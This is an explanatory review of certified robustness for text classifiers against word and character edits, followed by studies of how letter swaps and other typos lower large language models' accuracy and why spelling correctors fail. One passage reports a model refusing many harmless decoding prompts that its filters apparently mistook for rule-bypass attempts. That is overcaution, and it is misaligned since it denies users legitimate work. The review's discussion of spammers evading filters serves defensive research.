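Adversarial training offers no guarantee against edits that nobody has tried. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) provides such a guarantee by taking a vote over a classifier's predictions on randomly shortened copies of a text, a method that AdaptDel later refined. It counts edits in whole words, so changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful", changing it to "ebautiful", filling it with invisible characters and replacing it with "lovely" each count as one edit.

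The size of the guarantee follows from a short calculation. Suppose an attacker replaces r words and the system deletes each word with probability p. It deletes all r replacements with probability pʳ, and what remains could then have come from the original text. Only the other votes can change, so each label's share of the vote can rise or fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the winning label leads by a margin g, it is safe as long as twice this amount is no more than g. The largest safe number of edits is therefore

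r = ⌊log(1 − g/2) / log p⌋.

With a deletion rate of p = 0.9 and a vote lead of 0.96, r is 6. Even a unanimous vote would not raise r at this rate, so a stronger guarantee requires deleting more words. The same formula covers added and removed words.

| Texts | Average length in words | Words deleted | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy with deletion | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
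| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 words |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 words |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 words |

The classifier lost surprisingly little accuracy given that it received at most about a fifth of a text at a time. Accuracy fell most on film reviews, perhaps because a single word such as "not" can decide the label.

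Changes to spaces use up the guarantee faster. Turning "garden" into "gar den" counts as two edits because it replaces one word and adds another. An earlier method that covers only replaced words gives no guarantee in this case. Moving a word also counts as two edits, one to delete it and one to insert it elsewhere. A guarantee that covers six word edits could therefore cover ten swaps inside one word, or three added spaces. It could not cover a zero-width space in every word of an email, so a filter would still need to clean up those characters first.

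The other drawback is the amount of computation, which Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) put at around 2,000 runs of the model for each input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, they propose a check that needs only one run. They use the 2,000-run method on a few hundred examples in advance and set a confidence threshold from the results. The quick check then approves a label if the model's confidence on one randomly altered copy of the input is above the threshold.

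| Inserted tokens | Right and guaranteed, full method | Right and approved, quick check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 75.2% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 60.3% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 4.5% |

These figures are for news articles. By design, the quick check may also approve a label that an attacker has changed, for up to 5% of inputs on average. This limit assumes the original texts resemble the examples used to set the threshold. A spammer writes both the original text and the misspellings, and could look for texts on which the check is wrong more often. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the quick check first and running the full method only on the inputs it rejects, which recovers more approvals but saves less time than the quick check alone.

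Guarantees against single-character edits are still much weaker. On news topics, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' convolutional networks can certify a text in under a hundredth of a second, while trying every one-character edit took 29 seconds. Their guarantee also covers edits to end letters and spaces. But it held for at most 18.69% of short film reviews with one edit and 1.83% with two. With two edits, it held for 75.33% of long fake-news articles, though they tested only 50. Longer texts are easier to certify, probably because each character matters less.

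Huang and colleagues acknowledge in AdaptDel that edit distance is only a stand-in for meaning. None of these guarantees cover a paraphrase that replaces most of the words in a review, even when the verdict stays the same. Deleting "not" can reverse the verdict, but a classifier whose guarantee covers one-word edits must give the same answer with and without it.

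## Letter swaps and repair in large language models

Large language models learn from so much text, including typos, that they can often tell what a misspelled word should have been. If a model can interpret "beuatiful" as "beautiful" by itself, it may not need a separate corrector. The strongest models can restore badly scrambled prose when asked. But they still solve fewer problems when the wording contains letter swaps, and the correctors tried so far seldom help.

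### Restoring and using scrambled prose

The first striking result came in 2023, when GPT-4 restored scrambled news passages almost perfectly in tests by Cao and colleagues. The researchers also tested whether models could use scrambled text without writing out a corrected version first. They asked 346 multiple-choice questions, each with a scrambled passage that contained the answer. Because a model can guess some answers without the passage, they also measured accuracy with passages of random letters. If A is a model's accuracy with the original passages, S its accuracy with scrambled ones and R its accuracy with random letters, the share of the passages' benefit that survives scrambling is

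(S − R) / (A − R).

For GPT-4 this share was 87.8%, even when the letters of every word were in random order, including the first and last.

Scrambling every word of mathematical problems also had little effect on GPT-4, whose accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. However, the researchers left digits unchanged, so the models always received the right numbers. In a third test, on dialogues, scrambling reduced performance more on arithmetic questions than on other kinds, even with GPT-4.

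*Word Form Matters* found that context makes almost no difference to how Llama models process long jumbled words. It also measured how close the models come to the original meaning. The researchers took 7,556 samples from a set of encyclopedia passages and scrambled one long word in each, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship". They varied the share of interior letters scrambled and the share of surrounding words kept, using five levels of each. They then compared the internal representations of the scrambled and original words at every layer of three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. A similarity of 1 means the two representations point in the same direction.

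The similarity was close to 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the interior letters were scrambled, and only about 0.5 when all of them were. A single swap in "relationship" moves two of its ten interior letters, so these models probably recover most of the meaning of such a word. But the study measured only how similar the representations were, and a model may need more than that to solve a problem correctly.

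### Swaps in reasoning problems

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to solve problems that contain swaps. They used four benchmarks:

- BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a passage.
- PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.
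- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems that take several steps.

The researchers swapped two adjacent characters in a randomly chosen 10% of words. They allowed swaps involving digits and end letters, as in "meltde" for "melted", which the usual constraints on attackers forbid. They tested four open models on 1,000 examples from each benchmark and repeated this with three random selections. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, they used only 100 examples per benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the swaps.

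| Model | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 84.7 → 75.8 | 69.3 → 54.1 | 41.3 → 33.6 | 39.7 → 20.1 | 58.8 → 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 63.0 | 49.3 → 35.4 | 69.8 → 42.0 | 69.6 → 53.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.5 → 82.6 | 84.3 → 64.5 | 69.3 → 46.9 | 80.4 → 58.6 | 80.4 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.8 → 81.2 | 89.2 → 72.1 | 86.3 → 70.8 | 84.5 → 56.9 | 86.9 → 70.2 |
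| GPT-4o | 90 → 85 | 92 → 92 | 84 → 83 | 85 → 67 | 87.8 → 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 → 87 | 95 → 88 | 83 → 86 | 97 → 82 | 90.8 → 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 89 → 86 | 91 → 90 | 86 → 78 | 96 → 73 | 90.5 → 81.8 |

Every model lost accuracy on average, and most had their largest drop in mathematics. Qwen3.5-9B's mathematics accuracy fell from 84.5% to 56.9% when 10% of the words had letter swaps, a loss of about a third of its correct answers. On average, the four open models solved 54.9% of the mathematics problems when 5% of the words had swaps, but only 11.2% when 30% did.

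Larger models did better but still lost accuracy. In a smaller test, Llama-3.3-70B lost 13 percentage points on mathematics but almost nothing on the yes/no questions. A passage often repeats the information that a yes/no question needs, while a mathematics problem usually gives each quantity only once.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 5.0 points with its reasoning mode off and 8.7 points with it on. In this mode, the model can work through a problem at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage because early misreadings carry through more steps. For swaps, a difference of this size could be due to chance, because with 100 problems, a score of 82% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. GPT-5.4 also gained three points from swaps on HellaSwag. The results do show that reasoning didn't remove the problem.

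Asking a model to write out its steps also did not eliminate the loss of accuracy caused by letter swaps. In a separate test, this instruction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but the model reached only 70% with the same instruction when the text contained swaps.

All these swaps were random, so the scores overstate robust accuracy.

### Unfamiliar fragments

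A letter swap often breaks a familiar word into subword tokens that a model has seldom seen together. Zhu and colleagues call this fragmentation and consider it the main cause of the lost accuracy. To rule out extra length as the cause, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a problem without breaking any words. Qwen3.5-9B still solved 84.0% of the mathematics problems, almost as many as without the fillers.

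They also examined 4,160 cases in which a model had answered correctly before swaps or keyboard errors altered the text. Answers became wrong more often as fragmentation increased. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of an error by 1.93, or by 2.84 after allowing for the change in length. But the analysis combined texts with 5% to 30% of their words altered, and texts with more fragments also had more wrong letters, so the analysis can't show that splitting the words caused the errors.

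In their controlled experiment on 500 mathematics problems, swaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 69.4% to 68.2%. This result is hard to explain because the same model lost 27.8 points in the main test, on the same benchmark and with the same share of words altered.

Splitting words into unusual tokens without changing any letters separates the effect of the splits from the effect of changed letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this to whole prompts on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. On the grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.0% to 70.3%. It lost about 12 points with unusual splits throughout the text, compared with 28 points in the main swap test, where only one word in ten had changed. The two tests used different prompts, but the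 comparison suggests that changed letters add to the damage from unusual splits.

Models seem to learn some of this tolerance during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that over OLMo-2-7B's initial training on general text, unusual splits and typos changed the model's internal representations less and less, except in the last layer. Zheng and colleagues found that models could respond fluently to unusually split text only after further training to follow instructions. Before that, OLMo-2 and Llama 3 models produced misspelled nonsense, as if imitating a careless writer's errors.

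The number of fragments also poorly predicts the damage. With Llama-3.3-70B, Zhu and colleagues compared swaps with the errors that software makes when it reads scanned pages, such as confusing similar-looking characters. The scanning errors produced more fragments, but the model still solved 91% of the mathematics problems, compared with 79% with swaps and 95% with clean text. The researchers suggest that scanning errors produce fragments the model encountered in training. Another possible reason is that swaps can reorder the digits of a number, which changes the answer without breaking up a word.

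### Damage to attention and content

When a language model processes a token, it gives different weights to the other tokens in the text, a mechanism called attention. Zhu and colleagues found that altered words receive a disproportionate share of attention. When one word in ten had swapped letters, the fragments of those words received about 31% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

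Llama-3.1-8B apparently needs the fragments to recover the original words. When the researchers reduced the attention it gave to unusual tokens, its accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 31 points.

The researchers then tried to repair attention and content separately. They ran each model on the original and altered versions of a problem. In the altered run, they restored the original attention pattern, the original token content (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens), or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each repair recovered on 100 mathematics problems. A negative value means accuracy fell further.

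| Model | Points lost to swaps | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone made every model worse, significantly so in three of the four. The model then weights the right positions correctly, but those positions still contain the wrong content. Restoring content alone gave a significant improvement only in Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models.

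In all four models, restoring both attention and content had a significantly greater effect than the sum of the separate effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, the separate effects add up to 56 − 41 = 15%, but the combined effect was 71%. The researchers conclude that swaps damage attention and content together, so repairing only one is unreliable. The percentages are imprecise, especially for Qwen3.5-9B, which had lost only 14 points in this sample, so each problem counts for about 7% of its loss.

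### Attempts to repair the prompt

A corrector that restored the text before the model received it would avoid both kinds of damage. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the fragments of each altered word with the original tokens, which returned accuracy to its original level in all four open models. This result was guaranteed, since the models were then working on the original problems, but it makes clear that the models can still solve the problems and that the difficulty lies in recovering the text.

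None of the practical methods came close. In the first tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions per benchmark using one of three methods: a spell checker, a prompt that allowed for noisy text, or its own rewrite of the question. In a separate test with other questions, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the questions instead. The accuracies below are for text with swaps and are derived from the published recovery percentages.

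| Treatment | BoolQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 83% | 81% |
| Swaps, no repair | 73% | 67% |
| Spell checker | 72% | 63% |
| Prompt that allows for noise | 65% | 60% |
| Model rewrites the text itself | 11% | 67% |
| *Separate test:* original text | 79% | 69% |
| Swaps, no repair | 71% | 49% |
| Larger model rewrites the text | 71% | 49% |

No treatment raised accuracy on letter swaps in either benchmark. But for keyboard errors in the yes/no questions, the spell checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy, and the larger model recovered all of it.

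Self-repair scored 11% on the yes/no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers attribute this to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. A score this far below chance also suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. If so, a better prompt or a separate rewriting step might do less harm.

They also built a corrector that works with the model's tokenizer. It flags words that are rare, improbable or split into unusually many pieces for their length, and replaces each one with the most frequent vocabulary word within two edits. A more cautious version considers only words one edit away and leaves the flagged word unchanged if it finds no suitable candidate.

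The two versions restored 67% and 70% of the altered words. The researchers also report a "false-repair rate" of 22% to 25% but don't define it. They attribute it to the part of the corrector that flags words, so it probably means the share of flagged words that were already correct.

They tested the corrector with four models on two benchmarks. It did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the eight model-benchmark pairs, and it significantly lowered accuracy for one. On text without swaps, it did no significant harm but brought no benefit.

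Restoring two-thirds of the altered words didn't help, partly because wrong corrections can be worse than the misspellings. In the sentence "The machine runs fuor hours a day", "fuor" is one swap from "four" and one deletion from "for", which is far more common. A corrector that chooses the more common word will output "The machine runs for hours a day". This sentence is fluent but has lost the number, whereas the model might have recognised "fuor" as a misspelling of "four".

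Signature lookup would have returned "four", because "for" has too few letters. None of the repair tests used a corrector that relies on which letters a word contains, though that is the obvious choice against interior swaps. The semi-character network does rely on them, and it restored about 99% of the jumbled words in its vocabulary. The poor results therefore don't rule out a useful corrector for swaps, though even one that restored every word would leave the numbers unchanged.

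### Swapped digits

Suppose a problem reads: "A bakery sells 48 cakes in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many does it sell that day?" The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. If someone swaps the digits of 48, the answer becomes 84 + 42 = 126. "84" is as valid a number as "48", so no dictionary can show that it is wrong, and it doesn't break into strange fragments. A signature doesn't help either, because a two-digit number has no interior digits.

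Zhu and colleagues looked at 237 cases in which one of the four open models had solved a mathematics problem correctly before the swaps. The answer became wrong in 77% of the cases where a swap hit a number and 33% of the cases where none did. After allowing for this difference, neither the share of altered tokens nor the attention they received significantly predicted errors.

The swaps had hit words at random, so the researchers ran a more controlled experiment. They took problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an irrelevant stretch of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points in the first case and by 2.5 in the second, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. The fragments drew attention away from the rest of the problem in both cases, but the effect on accuracy depended on whether the model needed the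 damaged words.

Some of the accuracy lost on mathematics therefore comes from swaps that change what the problem means, rather than from a failure of the models. A person given the problem with "84" would also answer 126, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. The published results don't show how much of the loss these swaps cause. The 33% of answers that became wrong without a damaged number are better evidence of a weakness in the models, since most readers could still have understood those problems.

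A corrector can sometimes detect a swapped number from other information. If the bakery problem also gave the correct total for the day, 84 would not fit. A swap that turns "$48" into "4$8" is also detectable because the dollar sign is out of place. Otherwise, the only way to recover the number is to consult the writer or another copy of the text.

### Why models succeed in some tests and fail in others

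GPT-4 lost less than three points on mathematics problems when every word was scrambled, yet the newer GPT-5.4 lost 15 points when only one word in ten had swaps. The benchmarks differed, and Cao and colleagues left digits intact, while Zhu and colleagues allowed swaps to change them. Restoring prose also allows more errors than solving mathematics problems does. A passage with one wrong word in 50 counts as almost perfectly restored, but if that word is a quantity in a mathematics problem, the answer will be wrong.

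Typing errors lower models' scores even when numbers are left intact. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested 18 open models on realistic typing errors, including swaps, but did not alter digits or number words such as "three". With errors in 10% of the words, the instruction-trained models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their average score, depending on the model family and size. Mathematics was again among the tasks with the largest losses, with the Gemma models dropping from about 48% to 33% when 40% of the words contained errors.

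A model is much more likely to recover altered text if it knows how the text was altered. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote problems from a difficult mathematics competition in 13 ways, one of which reversed the letters of every word. In nearly all cases they told the models the exact rule and asked them to decode the problem before solving it. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

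The open models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged these prompts as attempts to bypass its rules. A filter that detects scrambled text may therefore block harmless requests, as keyword filters do.

Reversal is a much larger change than a swap, but it loses no information. With the rule, a model can turn "84" back into "48" without guessing. With random swaps, the model isn't told which words or numbers changed, and some of the original information is lost. GPT-5.4's success with reversed words therefore doesn't mean it could undo swaps equally well if asked to correct the text first.

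A model may recognise a typo without recovering from it. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, put swaps, deletions and keyboard errors into 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. All three small OpenAI models they tested generally became less accurate. GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo...", although the prompt asked only for the letter of the answer.

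The value of a separate corrector therefore depends on the model and the task. GPT-5.4 with reasoning off lost only one point on yes/no questions about a passage, so a corrector could improve its score only a little and could easily lower it. A corrector could help much more with smaller models or with mathematics, but the correctors tested so far have not produced that improvement. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these swap tests. Later models may recover more of the words, but they could not recover a number that appears only once in the text and has been altered.
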